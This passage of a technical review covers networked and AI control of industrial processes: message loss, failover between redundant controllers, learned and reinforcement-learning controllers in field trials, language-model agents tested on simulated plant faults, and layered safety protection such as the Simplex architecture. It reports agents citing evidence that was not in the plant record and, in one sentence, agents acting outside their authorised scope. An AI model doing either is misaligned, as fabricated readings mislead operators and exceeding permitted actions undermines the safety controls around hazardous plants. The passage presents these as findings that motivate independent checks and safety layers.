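Networks also lose messages. A controller that misses a reading can use a model of the process to estimate the current temperature from the last reading it received. But in an unstable process, the error in that estimate grows exponentially until the next reading arrives.

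In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) worked out how many readings must arrive to keep the error in check. Suppose a sensor sends a reading every T seconds, and each reading arrives with probability λ, whatever happened to the others. Over T seconds without news, the error grows by a factor of e^(aT), so its square grows by e^(2aT). A reading that arrives removes most of the accumulated error. On average, each step therefore multiplies the old squared error by (1 − λ)e^(2aT). The average stays bounded only if this factor is below 1, which means

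λ > 1 − e^(−2aT)

The threshold is about 3 per cent of readings for the reactor with one reading a second, and 63 per cent for the fast process with a reading every 50 ms.

"Bounded on average" is a weak guarantee, because the bound may be far above the trip limit and individual runs may be far worse than the average. If 5 per cent of the reactor's readings arrive, which is well above the threshold, the controller receives about 180 an hour, and roughly eight times an hour it waits at least a minute for the next one. An unseen full disturbance can take the uncooled reactor from its target to the alarm in 59 seconds. The theorem also covers only the estimate, and even a controller with a perfect estimate cannot help if its commands do not reach the valve.

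The assumption of independent losses matters even more. If 1 per cent of readings go missing independently, the chance that ten in a row fail is 1 in 10²⁰. But a forklift parked in front of an antenna can block every message while it is there, and an intruder can do the same on purpose. At one reading a second, one 36-second gap every hour also loses 1 per cent of readings. That gap is long enough for the reactor to pass its alarm if extra cooling stops while the full disturbance is holding it at 1.5 °C. Both networks have the same loss rate, so an engineer also needs the distribution of gap lengths to tell them apart.

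### Measured delay and jitter

A conventional PLC sets a high standard for regular timing. *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) reports that a PLC with a 50 ms cycle, logged for 24 hours, had an average cycle of 50.04 ms and jitter of about 0.014 ms.

Rácz and Reider (2025) compared five arrangements in *Potential gains of communication-compute-control co-design* to see what happens when the controller becomes software on a server. They measured jitter as the standard deviation of the time between packets of PROFINET, a common industrial network protocol.

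| Controller | Jitter |
|---|---|
| Hardware PLC | 36.6 µs |
| Software PLC on purpose-built hardware | 23.4 µs |
| Software PLC on an ordinary server, hypervisor running directly on the hardware | 286 µs |
| Software PLC on an ordinary server, Linux hypervisor, network card reserved for it | 279 µs |
| As above, with a network card that several PLCs could share | 293 µs, unstable |

On purpose-built hardware, the software PLC was steadier than the hardware one, so the increase came from the ordinary server and its virtualisation. Even 293 µs is less than 1 per cent of the 44 ms limit. But the last arrangement occasionally stopped working during a one-hour test, and someone had to restart its real-time operating system. Its jitter was only 5 per cent higher than in the stable arrangement above it, so jitter was almost no help in predicting the failures.

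These measurements are a poor guide to the exact performance of current products, because the software PLC was a 2010 version and the project they come from had been described by Ericsson, the authors' employer, by 2018. *How Real Time Are Virtual PLCs* (2022) compared a software PLC inside a virtual machine with one running without a hypervisor and found that they performed similarly for applications that need responses within 10 ms.

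Most of the delay in a control loop can arise near the field device rather than on the way to a distant cloud. *A Cloud Continuum Research Infrastructure for Distributed CPS Experimentation* (2026) reports on automated runs on a research testbed. In the control workload, data took 65 ms on average to get from a physical edge device to the fog node and another 19 ms to reach the cloud, which made its decision in 0.4 ms. Speeding up the cloud or the link to it could therefore have removed less than a quarter of the delay. In a separate monitoring workload, the cloud's data-processing software took over two seconds, far longer than the data took to get there.

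Cloud connections can also be steady. *C-POD* (2026) measured average jitter of about 0.6 ms in data streamed from Amazon's cloud to an edge server, with two brief spikes above 1.75 ms. The test was short and one-way, did not include a control loop, and provides no evidence about rare interruptions.

*Sugar Shack 4.0* (Bernard, Grondin and Lavoie, 2025) describes a maple syrup plant in Quebec where a local server, rather than a PLC, runs the automation logic. Over the 2025 season, the server controlled 50 valves and three pumps. A typical message took about a tenth of a second, but two to three seconds passed between a command and the first reported movement, partly because the devices reported their positions only once a second. Valves typically reached their new positions after about six seconds. The network delay hardly mattered in this process because the shortest operation took 12 seconds.

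Bernard and colleagues also cite a motor-control experiment by Bigheti, Fernandes and Godoy (2019) in which small cloud-style services closed the loop. Round trips averaged 190 ms, well within the 300 ms control cycle, but the slowest took 355 ms.

Queues are one reason for such late results. *Stochastic End-to-End Latency Modeling of the IoT-Edge-Cloud Continuum* (Aghababaiyan, Gozalvez and Coll-Perales, 2026) models a local processor that handles randomly arriving tasks one at a time. If it can complete μ tasks per second and λ arrive, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(μ − λ), and the chance that a task takes longer than t seconds is e^(−(μ−λ)t). A processor that can complete 100 tasks a second and receives 50 returns results in 20 ms on average, but 11 per cent take longer than 44 ms. At 80 tasks a second, 41 per cent take longer than 44 ms.

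The full model adds the radio network, the internet and the servers. In this model, changes in traffic degrade the performance of tasks sent to the edge or cloud more than irregular arrival times do, and demanding tasks with tight deadlines perform best on the local device. These results come from calculations, not field measurements, but they explain why a link that passes a test in light traffic may fail when traffic is heavy.

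### What time-sensitive networking and 5G guarantee

Time-sensitive networking (TSN) reduces the time urgent messages spend in queues within the network. The devices and switches share a precise clock, and the switches can reserve time slots for urgent messages only. Some configurations also send copies of a message along two separate paths, so that one broken cable does not interrupt delivery. An engineer can calculate a message's latest possible arrival time if the sender keeps to its declared rate and every switch on the path follows the schedule.

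This guarantee covers only the managed network. It does not cover the public internet between the plant and a data centre, or the time a task waits for a processor after its data arrive. A message that arrives on time may also contain a wrong reading.

Radio is harder to schedule than cable because the signal changes when people, vehicles and metal objects move. Recent 5G standards include a mode for ultra-reliable, low-latency communication, and the newest Wi-Fi equipment can send over several links at once. Jin and colleagues favour these technologies but conclude that the new infrastructure offers "almost-deterministic communication at best" and is designed with too little attention to computing and control.

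Rácz and Reider measured control delay on a robot arm. Over a cable, about 6 ms passed between a command and the first feedback that reflected it. A private 5G network added about 18 ms, for a total of about 24 ms, which would fit within the 44 ms limit of the fast process. No packets were lost. Feedback arrived every 2 ms on average, as often as the robot sent it, but most of it came in bursts of two to four messages with pauses between them.

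Older industrial protocols do not tolerate such irregularity well. PROFINET typically reports a communication failure after three cycles without valid data. In an earlier test over a public 4G network with a 16 ms cycle, it reported three failures in ten minutes. With shorter cycles, it could not establish a connection. Many industrial systems respond to a communication failure with an emergency stop, so a radio gap of 50 ms can halt a line even when the process could have tolerated the delay.

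Rácz and Reider propose designing the controller to handle gaps in commands up to a known maximum length. A small neural network continues the robot's movement when commands are missing, which made the predicted path about ten times more accurate. A second method slows the planned movement enough to keep it safe through a gap. Combining the two shortened the movements by up to 45 per cent compared with using each separately. They tested both methods in simulation with artificial gaps. The approach depends on knowing the maximum gap length and having time to recover between gaps, and an outage breaks both conditions.

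### Why an availability percentage is not enough

A supplier that promises 99.9 per cent availability may still be out of service for about 8.8 hours a year. As with the furnace optimiser, the effect depends largely on how long each interruption lasts.

Suppose the cloud controls the example reactor and is holding it at 1.5 °C against the full disturbance. Then the connection fails and the extra cooling stops. After t seconds the temperature is

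x = 4.5e^(t/60) − 3

It passes the alarm after 35 seconds and trips the reactor after about 64. A gap of 63 seconds ends at 9.9 °C, just below the trip point. The supplier's promise allows 8.75 hours of gaps in a year. If that time were divided into 500 gaps of 63 seconds, they would not trip the reactor, but a single gap of 8.75 hours would trip it in the second minute.

Even the 500 short gaps are harmless only if they are far enough apart. After a gap of 63 seconds, the valve needs another 71 seconds at full cooling to bring the temperature back below the alarm threshold. If a second gap begins before then, the reactor trips much sooner. A useful contract would therefore cap the length of each interruption and the yearly total, and set a minimum time between interruptions.

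The outcome also depends on what the valve does when commands stop. Returning to normal flow gives the 64 seconds just calculated. If the valve holds its last position, the cooling still balances the heat at 1.5 °C, but only as long as nothing changes. An error of 0.1 °C on the warm side would grow to the trip limit in under four and a half minutes. Opening the valve fully prevents the trip but cools the reactor below its target within eight seconds, and the continued cooling may ruin the batch. In Bernard and colleagues' design, a panel that loses its connection pauses its pumps, but the valves may stay open because the server isolates the affected section.

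### Detecting failure and switching to a standby

Before a standby controller can take over, the system has to detect that the active one has failed. The usual method is a heartbeat, a short message that a controller sends at fixed intervals while it is working. If no heartbeat arrives within a set time, the receiver treats the controller as failed. Ordinary jitter causes false alarms if this timeout is too short, but lengthening it leaves the process without control for longer after a real failure.

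Gu, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2026), in *A Kafka-Centric Communication Fabric*, describe a system that their company, Liveline Technologies, runs on real production lines. Software on site reads data from the PLCs, calculates better settings, partly with machine learning, and sends them back. Its components send heartbeats every one to two seconds. If the heartbeats stop, or if too many values are missing, the affected control disengages and the process returns to the PLC's own safe behaviour.

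Each reading in this system also carries a time stamp, and the software does not act on data more than about two seconds old. The whole loop is designed to take one to two seconds, although the allowances for its stages add up to as much as four. Gu and colleagues argue that the total is lower because the stages overlap, but they measured only the message broker, which adds milliseconds. Overlap lets a system process more readings per second but does not make any single reading arrive sooner, so the age check gives better protection against delay than the designed loop time.

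Standby controllers differ in how ready they are. Johansson, Leander and colleagues (2025), in *Checkpointing and State Transfer for Industrial Controller Redundancy*, distinguish three kinds:

- A cold standby is an unpowered spare that a technician installs.
- A warm standby is switched on but starts the control program only when it takes over.
- A hot standby already runs the program, but its outputs do not reach the valves.

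Warm and hot standbys need the active controller's internal state, such as the total of past errors. They must already have it when that controller crashes, because there is no time to transfer it then. In each cycle, the active controller reads its inputs, calculates, sends its new state to the standby and only then writes its outputs. Once the valve has received the output of cycle 100, the standby must hold the state from the end of cycle 99 or later. With an older state, it could send the valve an outdated command. The group, most of whose members work at ABB, found no existing protocol with all the features it wanted for this transfer, so it designed one. The new protocol handled lost packets well but was slightly slower than the best alternatives.

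General orchestrators handle sudden failures less well. *Kubernetes as an Availability Manager for Microservice Applications* (2019) found that Kubernetes could keep sending requests to a failed copy of a service until it detected the failure, and that its automatic repairs alone did not provide enough availability. Running several copies at once cut downtime considerably. *A generic approach for reactive stateful mitigation of application failures* (2024) reports recovery times for a mobile robot. The researchers set the detection time to 500 ms. Restarting a container then took another 2.9 seconds on average, while connecting the robot to a fallback that was already running took 0.1 seconds.

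The next table applies these times to the example reactor, starting at 1.5 °C with the full disturbance and no extra cooling. The last column does the same for the fast process, with a disturbance 600 times stronger. For the redundant pair, it uses the recovery time of 10 to 100 ms that ABB researchers call typical.

| Recovery method | Time without control | Reactor | Fast process |
|---|---|---|---|
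| Redundant controller pair | 10 to 100 ms | 1.5 °C | 2.0 to 9.2 °C |
| Switch to a running fallback | 0.6 s | 1.5 °C | trips |
| Restart a container | at least 3.4 s | 1.8 °C | trips |

None of them affects the reactor much. The fast process trips after 106 ms, so even a good redundant pair may have only 6 ms to spare.

Planned moves of running software can take longer than any of these. Bernard and colleagues cite work by Mellado and Núñez on a PLC running in containers, where saving the state for a move took 9.7 seconds for a standard controller and 53.9 seconds for the operator's screen. If the controller did nothing for those 9.7 seconds, the reactor would reach 2.3 °C. That is acceptable for one move, but an orchestrator that moved the controller every few seconds to balance load would leave the reactor without control much of the time.

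### When two controllers are both in charge

A missing heartbeat means that either the active controller or the network between it and the standby has failed. If the network has failed, the standby takes over while the active controller is still working, and both send commands.

*Consistency Before Availability*, by Johansson, Rågberger and colleagues, describes a failure in which two network faults leave one controller connected to field interfaces A and B, and the other to B and C. Each controller substitutes preset values for the sensor readings it is missing, so the two calculate different commands, and interface B receives both.

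Numbered commands, which protect a PLC during a planned move, only partly solve this problem. Interface B can reject the controller with the lower number, but interface A receives commands only from the old controller and cannot detect that a newer one exists.

The ABB group's solution uses a reference point in the network, normally a switch, that is shared by both controllers. If the heartbeats stop, the standby tries to contact the reference point. It takes over if it gets an answer and stays passive if it doesn't. The active controller also checks the reference point, and gives up control if it can reach neither that point nor an agreed replacement, provided that a standby is known to be present. These rules are meant to prevent network faults from leaving the process with two active controllers, though they can leave it with none. Johansson and colleagues consider no output better than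 conflicting outputs, because the field interfaces can apply their preset safe values when they receive no output.

To save time, the standby may skip the check and assume that the controller has failed if heartbeats stop on two separate networks at almost the same moment. There is a small risk that this assumption is wrong and both networks failed together.

A majority vote is the standard way to avoid such conflicts in business computing, but it needs at least three computers to survive the loss of one, because one computer out of two is not a majority.

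Gu and colleagues seem to make the opposite choice, because they keep control available when the network splits. They can do so safely because the cloud never controls the line. The on-site system decides what job is running and sends a copy of its data to the cloud. If the internet link fails, control continues locally and the cloud receives the missing data later. They have not yet published measurements of that recovery.

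### Shared causes

Shared causes of failure can greatly increase the time that a redundant pair of servers is down. If two servers are each available 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, both are down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year. If 5 per cent of each server's downtime instead comes from causes that stop both, those causes alone account for 26 minutes a year when both are down, about fifty times as long. A third server exposed to the same causes would not reduce those 26 minutes.

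Two servers in one cloud region may share power, cooling, network equipment and a login service. Copies in different regions can still depend on one login service or on one internet connection at the plant. The equipment that decides which controller is in charge can also share dependencies with the controllers. Johansson and colleagues require that their reference point share neither a power supply nor a processor with a controller, since one fault could otherwise disable both.

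The orchestrator is another shared dependency. Jin and colleagues expect it to move urgent tasks closer to the equipment when the cloud fails, but an orchestrator running in the cloud would then be unreachable. At least the part that restarts local tasks has to run on site.

A faulty update can make both controllers fail, even if their hardware is well separated. A hot standby normally runs the same program on the same readings as the active controller, so an input that crashes one is likely to crash the other. Copying the state between them can also copy a corrupted value. Engineers can update the standby first, run it for a while without connecting it to the valves, and keep the old version on the active controller until they are satisfied with the new one. This catches errors that appear quickly, but not those triggered only by an unusual reading or a particular date.

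The reactor's PLC can avoid most of these shared causes if it stores the law c = 0.05x in its own memory, runs on a separate power supply and does not accept updates from the orchestrator. It can take over without the network if it has a local temperature reading and a working valve. If the cloud controller uses the same sensor and valve, they remain shared causes, and a sensor that reads low would give both controllers the wrong temperature.

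## How learned controllers and language-model agents act and fail

A command can also be wrong even if it arrives on time from a working computer. The law c = 0.05x is easy to check because it fits on one line. When AI calculates the command, an engineer can no longer work it out by reading the program and has to know how the controller learned and what data it uses. AI controllers fall broadly into three types: predictive control with a learned model, reinforcement-learning policies and language-model agents.

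### Predictive control with a learned model

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the process to choose commands. At each step, it searches for the series of commands with the best predicted outcome, given the latest readings, the targets and the limits. It carries out only the first command, then searches again from new readings at the next step, seconds or minutes later, so each measurement corrects part of the error in the previous prediction.

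For the example reactor with steps of ten seconds, the model would be

next x = 1.18x − 10.9(c − w)

The controller could choose the values of c that minimize the sum of x² over the next few steps, with c between 0 and 0.25 and x below 5. Suppose the reactor is 3 °C too hot and there is no disturbance. The best plan is full cooling for ten seconds, which brings x to 0.8, and then c = 0.09, which brings it to zero. If the full disturbance begins in the meantime, x is 1.4 after the first step, and the controller replaces the planned 0.09 with 0.15.

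In conventional MPC, engineers derive the model from physical equations or from tests on the plant, and it is often linear, as it is here. In learned predictive control, the prediction comes from a neural network or a similar program, which can represent effects that are hard to write as equations but can learn only from the plant's records.

### Reinforcement-learning policies

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. After each action, a training program scores the result with a number called the reward and adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. The trained controller is called a policy, a function that takes in the current readings and returns an action. For the reactor, the reward at each step might be −x², which is highest when the temperature is exactly on target. MPC searches for good actions while the plant runs, but reinforcement learning does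 most of that search during training, so a policy can choose an action with one quick calculation in every control cycle.

Some systems combine the two approaches. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one that ran the chillers, pumps and cooling towers of large buildings. Every five minutes it took in 50 measurements and returned 12 outputs, which were either set-points or commands to switch equipment on or off. Neural networks predicted each action's energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits. The system evaluated about 100,000 combinations of outputs and discarded those likely to break a limit. It usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally chose one with a less certain effect to learn from it. It had one minute to decide, and it retrained its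 networks every day.

The system built by the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022) can move valves directly rather than changing the set-points of other controllers. Its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), learns in a simulator before it controls the plant.

### Errors from data, simulators and rewards

Learned controllers are least reliable outside the conditions in their training data, and a plant's records can be narrower than they look. Suppose an engineer trains a model on a year of readings from the example reactor, all from a period when the PLC applied c = 0.05x. In those records, cooling always rises in step with temperature, so the reactor's equation becomes

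x′ = x/60 − 0.05x + w = −x/30 + w

A model that predicts −x/30 + w and ignores the valve fits every record perfectly, but it also implies that a hot reactor cools by itself. An optimiser that uses this model to save cooling water will set c to zero, and a reactor that is slightly too hot will then run away even without a disturbance. Searching again at every step does not help, because the model makes the same mistake at every higher temperature.

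Luo and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. The buildings' old controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings never changed in the historical data. The trained model often predicted energy use without using the actions, yet its average error on that data was low. The team exposed the problem by changing a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit in the model's input and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected. For later training, the team favoured data from days when the AI had been in control, because these covered a wider range of actions.

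Trial and error on a real reactor is dangerous, so engineers often train controllers in a simulator. Training then favours the actions that score best in the simulator, including those that work only because the simulator is wrong. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, and a real building gave them only about 300 samples a day.

Suppose the simulated cooling valve acts instantly, but the real one takes effect after six seconds. In the simulator, a steeper control law always holds the temperature closer to the target, so training might produce c = 0.5x, which leaves an offset of only 0.1 °C under the full disturbance. This law is unstable with any delay above about 3 seconds, according to the formula for delay limits. On the real reactor, the temperature would swing between roughly 0.5 °C below and 0.4 °C above the target, and the valve would open and close about every 30 seconds.

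A reward of −x² would barely penalize this, since the temperature stays within half a degree. But the valve would cycle about 2,800 times a day and wear out early. Engineers can subtract a penalty for valve movement from the reward, but they have to choose its size. If it is too small, the valve still wears out early, and if it is too large, the policy hardly reacts when the reactor heats up.

The cooling system's reward was based only on energy use, but the buildings also had to balance the running time of their chillers over several weeks, a common way to spread wear. Luo and colleagues removed the chillers' starting order from the AI's control because the effects of that order took weeks to appear, while those of most other actions took minutes or hours.

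### Field trials

In closed-loop control, the AI's commands reach the plant without a person approving each one. In an advisory (open-loop) system, an operator reads the AI's recommendation and decides what to do. Companies describe both in similar terms, but only a closed-loop trial tests whether the AI can control the process.

In a closed-loop trial from 17 January to 21 February 2022, Yokogawa's AI, FKDPP, controlled a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant in Japan. Operators had previously worked the valves by hand because rain, snow and sudden temperature changes upset the automatic controls. Before the trial, the companies trained the AI in a simulator built from the plant's design data, checked its decisions against past records and live readings, and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with those decisions. The plant's existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations,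 stayed in place. According to Yokogawa, the column ran for 35 days with essentially no human intervention, and its products met the standards for shipment.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and had lasted almost a year when Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, would adopt the system permanently. The same control model had kept working through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C and after modifications to the plant. Yokogawa claims a 40 per cent cut in steam, but the comparison is with manual control and covers the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. The supplier and customer measured the results themselves. A year of stable operation is good evidence that the policy could run this column, but weaker evidence for the size of the saving, because nobody alternated the system with manual control under similar conditions.

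Luo and colleagues had an AI and the existing controller run the cooling on alternate days for three months at each of two sites. They discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used about 9 per cent less energy at a university and 13 per cent less at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. It kept within the operating limits about as well as the old controller. The researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, so the test was not independent, but its design rules out many other explanations for the saving. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the result as real evidence but notes that it comes from two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment. Both trials ran between the hot and cold seasons, and the savings were smaller when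 the equipment was close to full capacity.

In a more recent closed-loop deployment, several coordinated FKDPP agents control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in the use of steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, with a detailed evaluation still under way. Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases and again kept the existing safety functions. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the agents can adapt to situations outside their training, but gives no measurements to support this. Measurements are needed because a model can easily fit its records and still mispredict the effect of a new action.

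Two projects at the German chemical company Evonik use learned process models and leave the decisions to people. In November 2026, Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reported on models in use at Marl and Antwerp. They combine AI with known physics and chemistry, draw on more than a million simulations that Evonik ran in advance, and recommend operating conditions within seconds. In the other project, Evonik's own researchers found that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6 per cent after operators received a dashboard in late 2024. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the dashboard's effect from that of other changes. The company is working on sending the results to the control system automatically.

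The other project, in Singapore, is closer to learned predictive control. Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced an open-loop pilot in which engineers use Imubit's models, trained on plant data, to compare "what-if" scenarios. The companies had no results to report in April and said they would decide on further use after a review. Suppliers also publish expected benefits before a system has run. For example, Honeywell estimated that an advisory platform at Nigeria's Dangote refinery would bring benefits of more than $60 million a year (*Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery*, Chemical Processing).

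### Comparison with well-tuned conventional control

The argument for AI control is strongest for processes where many variables interact nonlinearly, such as cooling plants. At one of Luo and colleagues' sites, two chillers used more energy than one at a low cooling load but less at a high load. The AI learned to use more power in the cooling towers in some conditions, because the colder water saved even more power in the chillers. Engineers can write rules for such trade-offs, but they have to work out thresholds for every combination of weather and load.

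It is much harder to say whether AI beats the best conventional methods, because these trials compared it with other baselines. The baseline controller in the cooling trial followed rules that engineers had retuned beforehand, which makes the savings more convincing. Luo and colleagues rejected MPC because each building would need its own detailed physical model, but their experiment does not show which method would save more energy.

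Yokogawa says that neither MPC-type methods nor PID control could automate the column. (A PID controller, the standard type in industry, responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.) But the published comparison is with people operating the valves by hand. With the same 18 months and simulator, a specialist might have found a conventional solution or confirmed that there was none.

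In the example reactor, a learned controller's measured improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Cutting the offset under the full disturbance from 1.5 to 0.6 °C would be a 60 per cent improvement over c = 0.05x, but the steeper law c = 0.1x achieves the same reduction if the delay is short. Adding a term for the accumulated error would remove the offset completely, so AI can add little in a single loop like this one.

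### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that sends plant data to a language model as text and carries out the reply by calling tools, such as a function that changes a set-point. Because the agent takes seconds or minutes to respond, it normally works above the ordinary controllers, doing part of an operator's job. Some researchers also use such agents to coordinate production-line schedules.

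*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested agents on a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. When monitoring software detected a fault, the agent received the current readings and alarms, a ranked list of likely causes, facts about the equipment and a list of permitted commands. It returned a plan of up to three commands with a justification. It could change set-points or the feed rate, start a spare pump, request auxiliary functions such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. In one version of the experiment, the agent could act every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other, it acted once per fault, and again only if a serious new alarm appeared or another pump failed.

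The researchers ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The table shows how many stops remained with four small language models and five ways of checking a plan before it reached the plant. The "second opinion" was another call to the same language model. The simulation predicted the next 30 minutes, and the rule check examined the agent's evidence, authority and procedure.

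| Language model | No check | Second opinion | Simulation | Rule check | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, every 5 minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, once per fault | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, once per fault | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, once per fault | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, once per fault | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The agents prevented many stops, often by starting a spare pump after the main one had failed. Ordinary PLC logic can also do that, and the benchmark compares the agents only with no intervention, so it does not show that a language model was necessary. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance, and larger differences are more informative. Rule checks nearly halved the stops for Llama, the smallest model, but the agent also had to prepare its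 plans differently for these checks, which may explain part of the gain. A second opinion from the same model worsened the results in two of the five rows.

The agents could not have prevented some of the remaining stops. In four scenarios, the condenser, which turns the column's vapour back into liquid, lost its cooling, and no single permitted action that the researchers examined could keep the plant within its limits.

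In other cases the agent did the damage itself, as in two scenarios where every command it issued was permitted. In the first, a drum was leaking, and an agent without a check lowered the drum's level set-point. The level controller then drew off more liquid, and the plant tripped about 13 minutes after the leak began instead of 36. In the second, the vent that releases hydrogen from the reactor had lost capacity. The agent repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure set-point, which kept the plant running past when it would otherwise have tripped. But these changes gradually emptied a drum elsewhere in the process, and the plant tripped after the original fault had gone.

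More information did not reliably prevent such errors. In a supplementary test on six failed scenarios, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini both sometimes proposed sending more liquid back to the column from a drum that was already draining, even though their input described the loop and the drum's contents. Neither is among the most capable models of 2026, so the result is weak evidence of how the best ones would behave.

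### Response times

Average decision time in OperAItor ranged from 8 seconds for GPT-5 nano without a check to 405 seconds for Mistral with the simulation check. The researchers paused the simulated plant while the agent worked, so the delay did no harm, but a real plant would have kept running. If the pump that returns liquid to the column fails and nobody intervenes, the plant trips after 6.9 minutes. In a separate test, the monitoring software needed about two minutes to confirm this fault. An agent that then took 405 seconds to decide would start the spare pump almost two minutes after the trip.

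The example reactor allows even less time, because it trips 64 seconds into an outage under the full disturbance. With the rule check, GPT-5 nano took 28 seconds on average, by which time the temperature would be 4.2 °C above target. With the simulation check, it took 118 seconds, and the reactor would already have shut down.

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) report faster agents on two smaller simulated plants. One call to the language model took 2 to 3 seconds. A complete run, with simulation, checks and repeated attempts, took on average 33 to 41 seconds for a liquid-mixing unit and 43 to 52 seconds for a stirred reactor. They consider these times acceptable for supervision and batch processes but not for tasks with hard real-time limits.

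### Invented readings and inconsistent answers

A language model produces plausible text, so a number it invents looks just like a measured one. If the example reactor's temperature signal were missing from the agent's input, the agent might still write that the temperature is steady at 0.4 °C and therefore reduce the cooling. In OperAItor, the rule check required the agent to cite entries in a protected record of plant data, and plans were repeatedly rejected because the agent cited evidence that was not in the record. A conventional program can reliably catch such citations by looking each one up. The lookup does not establish whether a genuine reading justifies the action. For example, the agent that lowered the level in the leaking drum could have cited a genuine reading.

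The same fault can also lead to different decisions. Vyas and colleagues repeated each fault ten times with two OpenAI models:

- When the reactor's cooling valve stuck almost closed, GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable plan in all ten runs, usually after about two rejected attempts. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four, and feedback never rescued a run in which its first plan had failed.
- When a pump in the mixing unit lost performance, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in five runs out of ten. It always switched on the equipment it needed but often started the damaged main pump as well.
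- When a sensor in the mixing unit was faulty, it succeeded in six. In the others it sent the liquid through a bypass although the normal route was still usable.

On the mixing unit, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51 of 60. On the reactor, they succeeded in 28 and 23 of 30 runs respectively, with a run counted as a failure if the backup had to take over. At the 95 per cent confidence level, 60 successes in 60 independent runs are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 5 per cent, and 10 successes in 10 with a rate of 26 per cent. A plant that relied on such an agent would need far more runs, preferably conducted by someone other than the agent's developers. Both studies come from the same laboratory at Imperial College London, which ABB helps to fund.

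Developers can reduce the variation in a language model's answers by setting its "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) describes an experiment that used this setting. The model may then repeat a wrong answer, and a small change in the input, such as a reading of 1.51 instead of 1.49, can still change the answer.

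Another approach is to train a language model for the specific task. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to control temperature. Before this training, its accuracy was only 39.5 per cent, even when it could correct rejected answers. The study uses a simple rule-based controller as its upper bound for consistency. Where such rules already work, a plant has little reason to replace them with a language model.

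AI developers reported in 2026 that some agents had acted outside their authorised scope. In OperAItor, the interface prevented the agent from changing trip limits or bypassing the safety system, so those restrictions did not depend on the language model following instructions.

Designers also have to decide what the system does when no plan passes the checks. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes agents that controlled two heaters on a laboratory rig. After a fixed number of attempts, the system applied the best action available, even if the checking agent had rejected it. Most versions of OperAItor sent no new command after four failed attempts and left the ordinary controllers running. For the example reactor, sending no new command is clearly better as long as the PLC is working, because the PLC's own control law works without the agent. But if the cooling valve has failed,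 sending no new command leads to a trip.

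## Safety layers that limit what the AI can do

An AI controller that nobody has fully verified can run a hazardous process if other equipment limits the harm its mistakes can do. Process plants have long put separate protection behind their ordinary controllers. AI control adds a safety filter and a backup controller in front of that protection. The table lists the layers for the example reactor, from the one nearest the AI to the last resort.

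| Layer | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | A metal stop preserves the normal cooling flow, and the PLC rejects any c outside the range 0 to 0.25 | The stop and a few lines of PLC code |
| Safety filter | Replaces a command that could make the reactor too hot | A temperature reading and a model of the reactor |
| Backup controller | Applies c = 0.05x when the AI or its computer fails | A temperature reading and the cooling valve |
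| Safety instrumented system | Stops the feed at 10 °C | Its own sensor, logic unit and shut-off valve |
| Mechanical relief | A spring-loaded valve releases excess pressure | The right size and a spring that still moves |

Hard limits are easy to implement, but they don't change with the state of the process. A command to add no extra cooling is sensible at the target temperature and dangerous at 8 °C, yet the limits permit it in both cases. In the OperAItor tests, agents tripped a simulated plant using only commands from the permitted list. The metal stop also lets engineers calculate the worst that the AI could do in a given time, and the layers above the trip depend on that calculation.

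### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that selects which controller runs the process. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) says it was developed about 20 years earlier and describes it as an architecture for process control. Recent examples mostly involve vehicles and robots, but a chemical reactor is close to the kind of system its inventors intended it for.

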